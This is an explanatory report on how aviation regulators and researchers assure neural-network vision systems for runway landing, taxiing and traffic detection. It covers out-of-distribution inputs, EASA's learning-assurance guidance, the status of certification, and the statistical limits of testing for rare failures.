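# Assurance of neural network vision on rare and unfamiliar inputs in aviation

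## What does a vision network do in an aircraft, and what is an out-of-distribution input?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than from rules that an engineer writes. Developers train such networks on camera images to find runways, estimate an aircraft's position while it lands or taxies, and detect other aircraft. Assurance is confidence that a system meets its safety requirements, justified by evidence that a regulator can examine. It is hard to obtain for vision networks because nobody can list every scene that a camera will record in service, and a network that works well on ordinary images may fail on a rare one.

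Most of the research concerns landing. Aircraft already find the runway with satellite navigation or the instrument landing system (ILS), which relies on radio equipment on the ground. A camera depends on neither, so *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats the camera's position estimate as an independent measurement to combine with the others. One worked example in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a landing aid for small aircraft in clear daytime weather, with a single forward-looking camera as its only external sensor.

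### From one image to a position

An aircraft approaching a runway might capture an image with its nose camera from a few kilometres away. In the pipeline described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a first network finds the runway in the image and crops the image around it. A second stage locates features of the runway, usually its four corners, in the crop. A third computes the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to the runway. Mistakes in one stage affect the stages after it. For example, if the crop cuts off a corner of the runway, the later stages have no good way to recover it.

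The first two stages can also be a single network. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use one that outputs several candidate runways, each with a bounding box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and four corner positions. The software keeps the candidate with the highest score if that score is at least 0.25. A small change in the image can therefore make the output jump if it gives a different candidate the highest score.

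The last stage is ordinary geometry. The real coordinates of the runway corners are known from surveys, and for any trial pose a model of the camera gives the pixel at which each corner ought to appear. A solver looks for the pose that brings these predicted pixels closest to the ones the network found:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \lVert y_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \rVert^2$$

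Here $y_k$ is the pixel position that the network gives for corner $k$, $\xi_k$ is the corner's real position, and $\beta$ is the pose. Four corners supply eight numbers and the pose has six unknowns, so there is very little redundancy. In EASA's example, a filter then smooths the poses, and the cockpit display shows the aircraft's sideways and vertical deviation from the correct descent path, much as an ILS would.

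### Why a few pixels can mean hundreds of metres

A vision system with a single camera estimates distance mainly from apparent size. A runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears $w = fW/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A small error $\delta w$ in the apparent width shifts the estimated distance by about $d \cdot \delta w / w$. If the runway is 4 km away and ten pixels wide, a one-pixel error in width changes the estimated distance by about 400 m. Sideways errors are much smaller. If that runway is 50 m wide, each pixel spans 5 m, so moving the whole runway one pixel to the left in the image shifts the estimated position by about 5 m, as long as the camera's orientation is known. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a distant runway may be less than ten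 pixels wide and that errors above two pixels can put the estimated pose wrong by hundreds of metres, mostly along the track.

Even with a sharp camera, the distance to the runway can be hard to estimate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 4000 × 3000 pixel camera approaching a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. At 2 km, the near end of the runway is about 184 pixels wide, so by the formula above, a one-pixel error in width changes the estimated distance by only 11 m. But the solver must also estimate the aircraft's orientation. In a head-on view, moving forward and tilting the nose shift the runway corners in nearly the same way, so the solver can confuse the two. The paper reports the resulting uncertainty as a protection level, a cautious bound that the true error should exceed only with a small stated probability,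 even when one corner is badly wrong and no check has caught it. This bound is much larger than a typical error. With typical noise of one pixel in each corner coordinate, the along-track protection level at 2 km exceeded 700 m, compared with 24 to 52 m sideways and vertically. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the along-track bound fell below 140 m.

Theau and Ducoffe ran the solver on 1,000 runway images and found a median position error of about 70 m with the true corners and about 201 m with the network's corners. On a standard three-degree descent, an error of 200 m along the track corresponds to about 10 m of height. That matters little at 3 km but a great deal over the threshold, although the runway is also much larger in the image by then.

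### Taxiing and detecting other aircraft

Boeing supplied a team at Berkeley with TaxiNet, a research network for steering an aircraft on the ground. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a setup in which a forward-facing camera on the right wing sends images to the network. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

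The controller can be very simple. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a Cessna 208B taxies at 5 m/s with a steering angle of $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$, where $p$ is the estimated offset and $\theta$ is the estimated heading error. Any mistake in either estimate therefore directly changes the steering angle. A variant in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shrinks each runway image to 8 × 16 pixels, partly to keep the network small enough for proof software to handle.

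Detecting other aircraft is part of detect-and-avoid, which Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) mention alongside automated landing in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. The network searches the camera's view for traffic so that a pilot or an autopilot can keep clear of it. Geometry offers less of a cross-check than it does for landing, because an approaching aircraft, unlike a runway with surveyed corners, may be of any type and in any position.

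### Training, testing and misplaced confidence

To prepare a landing network, people mark the four runway corners in thousands of images. The training procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the distance between the predicted and marked corners. Developers hold back other images as test data to measure performance on scenes not used in training. In EASA's example, the developers take runways and landings into account when splitting the data, so that the test includes runways the network was not trained on. Separate groups assemble the training and test sets.

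Performance usually drops from training images to test images. The landing network of Valentin and colleagues had a mean corner error of 1.6 pixels on its training images and 4.4 on test images. The median on the test images was only 1.9, so the network did well on most of them. A minority of hard images, with the runway hidden or partly out of frame, raised the mean, and these matter more for assurance than the median does.

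Many networks also output an uncertainty with each prediction. The 2025 system of Valentin and colleagues outputs a standard deviation for every corner coordinate. Its training penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted deviation, and deviations that are wider than necessary. On images like those in training, the uncertainty can be well calibrated, meaning that a 90 percent range contains the true corner about 90 percent of the time. However, the prediction and its uncertainty come from the same parameters, trained on the same images, and training does not determine what uncertainty the network will output on a new kind of image. The network may output a very small deviation for a badly misplaced corner, so Valentin and colleagues do not rely on the predicted uncertainty alone as a safety check.

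### Which inputs are unfamiliar?

Several different boundaries separate ordinary inputs from troublesome ones, and people often confuse them.

Engineers write down the conditions they designed the network to work in, called the operational design domain (ODD). EASA expects the ODD to state the range and distribution of each operating parameter. For the landing aid, these parameters include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete ODD for runway detection. The runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible in clear daylight, and the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out (about 150 m to 5.6 km), with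 a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Position and attitude sensors can check much of this without analysing the image.

The second boundary comes from the training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Developers have only a finite sample from that distribution, so any practical test for OOD inputs needs a cutoff, set statistically or by judgement. Dario and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. A covariate shift, such as haze or glare, changes how a scene looks but not what it contains. A semantic shift changes what the scene contains, for instance by adding a type of vehicle that appears in no training image.

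EASA defines an edge case as a situation that occurs rarely with respect to one ODD parameter, and a corner case as one that is rare on at least two. An approach in the last minutes of permitted daylight would be an edge case, and it would be a corner case if the aircraft were also near the sideways limit. Neither term implies that the network fails or that the training data lack such images. This causes some confusion, because in work on self-driving cars "corner case" often means an input on which the model errs. EASA uses "novelty" for an input that satisfies every parameter in the ODD but would have been outside it if the engineers had thought to include one more. An insect on the lens is a plausible example if no parameter covers dirt on the lens.

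Dario and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. The boundary of this set matters most for safety, but nobody can draw it in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. Valentin and colleagues use the related term "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an image where the network's internal features do not include the runway structure its predictions normally depend on. An image can be out of scope under the first definition but not the second if those features are present but the network still gets the runway corners wrong.

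A runway example shows how much these sets differ. Suppose a network has the ODD just described and its training images contain no strong glare.

- On a clear afternoon, low sun glares off the tarmac. The image is inside the ODD and OOD, and the network places all four corners correctly. It has generalised, and the image is within its model scope.
- On another clear day the view closely resembles hundreds of training images, but the network puts two corners on a parallel taxiway. The image is inside the ODD, in-distribution and outside the model scope.
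- The aircraft is 5 nautical miles out, beyond the cone. The image is outside the ODD whatever the network does with it. It may well find the runway, but nobody has undertaken to show that it will.

A detector that rejected every OOD image would discard the harmless first image and accept the second. Training data may also include images outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against their own ODD, only 7,868, about 64 percent, were inside it. They removed the rest before training.

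### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is one cause of failure on unfamiliar images, and the main reason to look inside a network. It occurs when a network comes to depend on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. For example, if every training runway lay in mown grass, a network could reduce its training error by locating the edge of the grass instead of the edge of the tarmac. This shortcut would produce excellent scores on test images from similar airfields but fail at a desert airfield.

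Valentin and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to tell from test data alone whether a network has learned a sound method or depends on such spurious correlations. They mention colour grading, haze and lighting as features that may help a network fit a fixed dataset without helping on new inputs. An engineer who could establish which features a prediction depends on might find the shortcut before the desert landing, but it is unclear whether present methods can establish this reliably.

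### How safe is safe enough?

For large transport aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Valentin and colleagues put the industry's actual fatal accident rates within one to two orders of magnitude of the target.

Not every function has to meet that figure, because EASA's principle is that the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable it must be. For conventional software, engineers assign a development assurance level based on how severe the consequences of an error could be, rather than calculating a failure probability. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce, and level A is the most demanding. The landing aid in EASA's example only displays advice to a pilot, but it could still contribute to failures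 classed as "hazardous", the category just below catastrophic. Connecting it to an autopilot would make the possible consequences more severe. For now, EASA intends to accept networks trained on labelled examples only in components below the two highest levels, A and B.

A wrong prediction on one image is unlikely to cause an accident by itself, because the filter may smooth it out or the pilot may notice. But a shortcut the network has learned, or an unfamiliar condition, can cause similar errors on every image of an approach, which smoothing does not correct. Interpretability tools, which explain a network's outputs or describe its internal features in understandable terms, are meant to expose such weaknesses before flight. Do they give adequate evidence that a network will behave reliably in rare and unfamiliar conditions? What do edge-case testing, formal proof, in-flight monitoring and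 the design of the surrounding system add?

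## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

Nobody could test flight software long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Authorities therefore ask for evidence that the developer wrote down what the software must do, built that and nothing else, and checked the result. The main standard for conventional code is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Some of the evidence it calls for has no equivalent in a trained network, so EASA has drafted separate objectives for the learned part of a system.

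### How developers assure ordinary flight software

Suppose a landing display must show a warning when the aircraft is below 200 feet and too far from the correct descent path. Engineers refine this requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. They record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code comes from. Reviewers read the requirements and the code, and testers write tests from the requirements.

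The developer then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. The warning might be one line of code that runs only if two conditions are true. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one test with both conditions true does that. Level B also requires the combined condition to be true in one test and false in another, which takes two tests. Level A tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

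Coverage is useful mainly because it reveals code that tests based on the requirements never execute. When there is such code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Slides by the safety certification firm exida give a similar account, in which tracing confirms that the software fulfils every requirement and coverage confirms that it contains nothing the requirements did not call for.

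### Where the method fails for learned weights

According to exida, neither technique applies directly to typical AI models. A requirement might be that the network must locate the runway corners to within two pixels in light haze. No identifiable group of the network's millions of weights implements that requirement, so engineers cannot trace it to specific weights. Reviewers cannot help much either, because they cannot tell whether a weight is wrong by reading its value.

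Code coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a single photograph of a runway executes nearly all of it. A developer could report almost complete coverage after one test and know nothing about how the network handles glare. Any unintended behaviour is in the weights, which code coverage does not measure.

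Aviation standards bodies reached a similar view early on. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 gap analysis, set out to explain how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) likewise calls a requirements-driven certification framework unsuitable for systems built from data.

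A developer can still test the whole component against its requirements, and EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of the code that runs the network. The main gap is assurance for the weights, but EASA also sees a problem with graphics processors, whose timing and internal interference are hard to predict and which will need their own guidance.

### The W-shaped process

EASA proposes to fill this gap with learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and rises through testing. The process for a learned component is W-shaped because the developer verifies the network twice, once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. For a landing network, the steps are roughly as follows.

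1. **Requirements.** The team states what the component must achieve, including how it will monitor its operating conditions and detect OOD inputs. The team also defines the ODD and the quality of data it needs, such as the accuracy of the corner labels. Specialists review whether the ODD includes the right parameters and ranges.
2. **Data.** The team collects images across the ODD, labels them and divides them into training, validation and test sets, with further objectives on whether the data are complete and representative. For safety-related uses, no image may be in both the test set and either of the others. The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope.
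3. **Learning plan.** Before training, the team chooses the type of network and the training algorithm. It also sets the measures of accuracy, stability and robustness, along with acceptable levels for each.
4. **Training.** The team trains several versions of the network and compares them on the validation images.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** The team measures performance on the test images, which should have played no part in the earlier choices. If the results lead the team to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be independent, and the team may need a new one.
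6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, perhaps with less precise arithmetic. They must identify each conversion and check its effect on behaviour.
7. **Verification of the installed model.** The team repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted network. It also tests the component on the target computer and then with realistic connections to the camera and other equipment.
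8. **Closing checks.** The team confirms that the earlier verification was complete, reconsiders whether the ODD and data were appropriate, and verifies the component's requirements in the full system.

The result is a thorough record of where the data came from and what the developer did with them, but it cannot be used to trace a requirement to particular weights. An auditor could confirm that the training images included haze and that the network did well on hazy test images, but could not identify which part of the network deals with haze.

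Developers also have some choice over the ODD. EASA lets them make the network's ODD narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates, so that it covers only conditions where the network performs as required. A team whose network does badly in fog could therefore exclude fog. This is a sensible way to limit a claim, but the aircraft can still fly into fog, and something other than the network must then detect it and respond.

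### Bounds on performance with new images

One objective asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the network might do in service than in development. EASA calls this a generalisation bound and gives an example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap $G$ between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation satisfies

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

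where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. More data tighten the bound and a more flexible model loosens it. If $d$ is one million, which is modest for an image network, bringing the gap below five percentage points would take about 3.5 billion training images.

EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests calculating bounds from test results. These bounds do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. Both kinds of bound assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the sample, so even a tight bound would give no information about performance on OOD images.

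### Robustness, edge cases and OOD inputs

For unusual conditions, EASA relies mainly on test cases, and it distinguishes stability from robustness. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as camera noise. The developer must verify it across the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. Robustness concerns adverse conditions. Its tests should include edge or corner cases (such as snow and fog), OOD inputs, and "adversarial" cases, which do not follow from any requirement but might still disrupt the network's behaviour. The developer must check both properties again on the installed model.

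This guidance requires developers to produce evidence about rare conditions, but it does not specify how much is enough, such as a number of fog images or a pass rate. The developer proposes the acceptable levels for each measure, which generally depend on the use. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically, a promising way to show robustness, but so far they appear to be limited to local evaluations.

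EASA is somewhat firmer about combinations of conditions, asking for a performance evaluation that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. If a landing network's ODD has ten parameters, each divided into five bands, there are 1,125 pairs of bands to cover, compared with nearly 9.8 million combinations of all ten parameters. A few dozen well-chosen images could in principle include every pair yet omit a combination of three conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway during a steep approach. Covering pairs is a reasonable minimum, but it would be weak evidence about corner cases if the team did little more.

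Some of the objectives also apply in flight. The system must be able to check whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs are within expected performance limits. It must also give a confidence level for each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. A network's own uncertainty estimate can be wrong on an unfamiliar image, so displaying a confidence level would not be enough to show that the system can detect OOD inputs.

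### What explainability is for

EASA uses the term "explainability" broadly enough to include these monitoring objectives. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information.

Explanations for engineers and certification authorities should support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the model, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. The developer must identify methods that meet these needs, either for the network as a whole or for individual outputs. For the whole network, EASA's suggestions include finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of it. For individual outputs, they include saliency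 maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. EASA describes this list as illustrative and expects it to change with research.

Explainability comes closest to serving as evidence of reliability under the third goal. In conventional software, coverage helps to find unintended functions, but a learned model has no equivalent check. EASA notes that the explainability objectives strengthen the case that such functions are absent. An explanation that exposed a shortcut, such as the mown grass, would be valuable. Failing to find a shortcut is much weaker evidence, because the method may have missed it and the objectives do not require a test of whether an explanation accurately reflects the network's computation.

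EASA also calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in the network's performance, and considers explainability impractical without that confidence. So explainability is required and contributes to the safety case, but the main evidence of reliability has to come from data, testing and verification. None of the engineers' objectives would let a developer use an explanation in place of a robustness test.

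Pilots need a different kind of explanation, one that builds trust and helps them anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions. A pilot close to the runway has no time to study a saliency map, so a plain indication that the camera's conditions are outside the ODD would probably be more useful. EASA relies on existing cockpit design requirements for systems that only add to what the pilot perceives. Its new explainability principles apply first to systems that help the pilot choose an action. For systems that work in a team with people, EASA also sets objectives for the system's "situation representation".

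Accident investigators, a third audience, need records complete enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, stored on a memory unit that can survive a crash. These records help to explain a failure and perhaps to prevent the next one, but they are not evidence that the first failure was improbable.

Pilots' representatives want a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, because current methods explain only part of what these networks compute. EASA is more permissive. It accepts that opening the black box may not always be possible, and that the developer may then need to deal with the remaining risk by other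 means. One example would be a conventional backup that takes over when the network's output looks wrong.

### Limits on how critical the network can be

EASA also controls the remaining risk by restricting where developers may use networks. Components with learned models cannot yet include items at level A or B. EASA set this limit because there is little operating experience with its guidance, and acceptable methods do not yet exist for some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

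A second restriction prevents developers from getting around the first. In conventional design, two independent items that back each other up can sometimes each have a lower assurance level than a single item would need. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component, so a developer cannot pair two networks and argue that each needs less evidence. EASA will reconsider this restriction when there is more experience.

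The network also must not change in service. Halldale reports that EASA's position is that learning must happen offline and any new version must be introduced through a controlled process. This at least means that the network in the aircraft is the one the developer tested.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Everything described so far comes from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. It is guidance and has no legal force by itself, although EASA can apply it to a particular project through conditions agreed with the applicant. Turning the guidance into general rules has taken longer.

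EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them as a team (Level 2). EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses unintended behaviour, uncertain outcomes and exposure to data from outside the intended operational domain, and that it initially limits how critical an AI system can be.

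The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* listed it as planned for 2026, but as of September it had not yet appeared.

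On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. If nobody is in the cockpit to notice that the system has misplaced the runway, the evidence about rare conditions would presumably have to be considerably stronger.

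EASA (2026) gave similar advice to other authorities in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. It suggested asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. It also warned that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

Developers still have no finished industry standard with detailed guidance on how to comply. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June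 2026 as the publication target. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in mid-2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk applications, and sets out principles more than specific certification requirements.

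NASA researchers have tried to supply some of the detail for the FAA. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list evidence that overlaps heavily with EASA's. Their list includes requirements, representative data, performance before and after installation, and robustness to disturbed or unexpected inputs. They say they have not considered how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality. US researchers have also explored replacing prescribed activities with a direct argument that a system has certain "Overarching Properties".

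### A first approval that keeps slipping

PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, was supposed to be the first real test of these ideas. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft. Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, reported that Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification in 2023, with EASA validating it at the same time. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, later gave early 2025 as the expected date.

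By June 2025, the expected approval date was the end of that year. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits, and that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for both PilotEye and a helicopter version. Level C is for software whose failure could have "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, but not the more severe hazardous or catastrophic effects. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager then said that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service.

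No certificate appears to have been publicly announced by December 2026. The defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and described Daedalean's technology as "certified" in its press release, without naming a certificate or a product. That is too vague to count as evidence of approval. The reason for the delays is also unclear, and they may have had as much to do with the business as with the network.

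Even if PilotEye is certified, it would set a limited precedent for landing systems. The pilots' association AOPA describes PilotEye as a redundancy to existing traffic-avoidance systems, so a pilot may have other ways to notice an aircraft that the network misses. A network that guides an aircraft to the runway in poor visibility may have no such backup, and its errors could be serious enough to place it in one of the two levels that EASA does not yet accept.

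## What can a test on held-out images prove about rare failures?

EASA suggests calculating performance bounds from test results. The lowest failure rate such a bound can establish depends mostly on the number of independent trials, which may be much smaller than the number of images.

### The bound from a perfect score

Suppose a network fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of images, and a tester draws $n$ images independently. The network gets all of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the tester rules out any $p$ that would give a perfect score less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left satisfies

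$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct answers out of 300, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. For a test of $n$ images, this upper bound is about $3/n$ with no errors and about $4.7/n$ with one. A network that fails on an average of one image in every $n$ still has about a 37 percent chance of a perfect score on the test.

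If each trial is an hour of flight, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and the count would have to restart if the network were retrained.

Suppose a landing network scores perfectly on 2,212 images of 79 runways, an average of 28 images per runway. With $n = 2{,}212$, the bound is about 0.14 percent. That calculation treats views of the same runway as separate trials, although they share markings and surroundings. If faded markings cause an error in one view, they will probably cause errors in most of the others. In the extreme case, the network either succeeds on every view of a runway or fails on every view. The test then contains only 79 trials, and the bound rises to about 3.8 percent.

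The effective number of trials is probably between the number of runways and the number of images. Survey statisticians estimate it as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number of images per runway, and $\rho$ measures how strongly failures on the same runway are correlated. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 2,212 images count as about 600 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.5 percent. But $\rho$ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so a cautious tester would count each runway as one trial.

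Consecutive video frames are even more alike. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, found that a landing network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds. The camera took six images a second, so roughly 18 consecutive images provided as much evidence as one independent image. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation first subtracted the average error of each approach and so ignored any error that persisted throughout, which smoothing cannot remove.

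### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software. They argued that no practical amount of testing could measure failure rates as low as aviation demands. Redundancy does not avoid the problem. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so the failures may not be independent. Showing that joint failures are that rare takes as much testing as measuring their rate directly.

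Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a related argument in terms of belief. Suppose an assessor starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, then sees a system run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be failure-free. An assessor who is confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a realistic test programme must have been nearly as confident before it began, for reasons other than the tests.

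One reply is that the network itself need not reach 10⁻⁹. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an example for the autonomous aircraft company Xwing. Other parts of the aircraft check the runway detector's output, so the detector is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo fleet was making more than 400 flights a week, so it could have recorded that many approaches in about a year and a half.

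This makes testing feasible, but the evidence in the example is much weaker. The final test set had 3,488 images from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one trial, a perfect score would bound the failure rate at 28 percent. The paper relies instead on sampling simulated conditions, and a search stopped early estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. The lower target also assumes that the other checks do not fail in the same conditions as the detector. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could demonstrate this kind of independence by testing.

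A second reply is to find the other reasons for confidence that Littlewood and Strigini's argument requires. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) considered a complicated component backed up by one so simple that analysis might show it to be free of faults. If the first fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is at most one chance in 1,000 that the second contains any fault, then under their assumptions the chance that both fail on a given use is at most one in 10 million. A vision network could be the complicated component, but it could hardly be the simple one, since it already makes errors on ordinary test images.

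Authorities already accept conventional software based on evidence of how the developer wrote and checked it. The safety record of airliners suggests this has worked well, but such evidence is weaker for a learned network.

Inspecting the network's reasoning might supply some of the missing evidence, but Durand and colleagues consider explanations useful only for debugging and unnecessary for certification, which in their view depends on the performance of the whole system. If they are right, tests and simulations have to provide nearly all of the evidence for certification, even for conditions that appear in neither.

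### Checking a dataset against the ODD

A bound from test results applies only to conditions like those in the test, so developers also need to check what the test set contains. A dataset is complete if it has images from every part of the operational design domain (ODD). It is representative if it has them in the proportions the aircraft will meet in service.

To check completeness, a developer can divide each operating parameter into bands, treat every combination of bands as a cell, and count the images in each cell. Balduzzi and colleagues did this for the aircraft's position. With ten bands per parameter, about 700 of the 1,000 cells contained images. The empty cells represented situations dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. Other plots showed that the team needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 m.

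The number of cells grows quickly. Suppose a team uses four bands of distance, three of sideways angle and three of descent angle, making 36 cells. Four sun directions and three sun heights bring the total to 432. Four kinds of weather make it 1,728, and six kinds of surroundings make it 10,368. A collection of 110,000 images would average about 11 per cell. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in every cell would take about 300 independent images per cell, or 3.1 million in total. A cell may be counted as covered when it contains a single image, but one correct answer rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

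Checking whether a dataset is representative means comparing it with the conditions pilots encounter. If 5 percent of approaches in flight records face a low sun, about 111 of 2,212 images should too. A statistical test such as the chi-squared test can show whether a difference is too large to attribute to chance. Passing is only modest evidence that the dataset is representative, because the test covers only the parameters that somebody recorded.

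A perfectly representative dataset is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a condition occurs on one approach in 10,000, a set of 2,212 representative images probably won't include it. Durand and colleagues recommend adding rare cases and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose thick haze affects one approach in 1,000, and the network succeeds on 300 independent hazy images. Its failure rate in haze is then probably below 1 percent, which would add less than one failure per 100,000 approaches. Random sampling would require about 300,000 images to include 300 hazy ones.

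This is a large saving, but it works only for conditions the team has thought of and whose frequency it knows. Many features of an image are hard to list. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that explicit parameters may not capture the full range of surroundings a runway could have. "Desert" or "forest" can be a band, but no practical set of bands would include every quarry, solar farm or half-finished road that might be beside a runway. Software can instead group unlabelled images by appearance, though engineers may struggle to interpret the groups.

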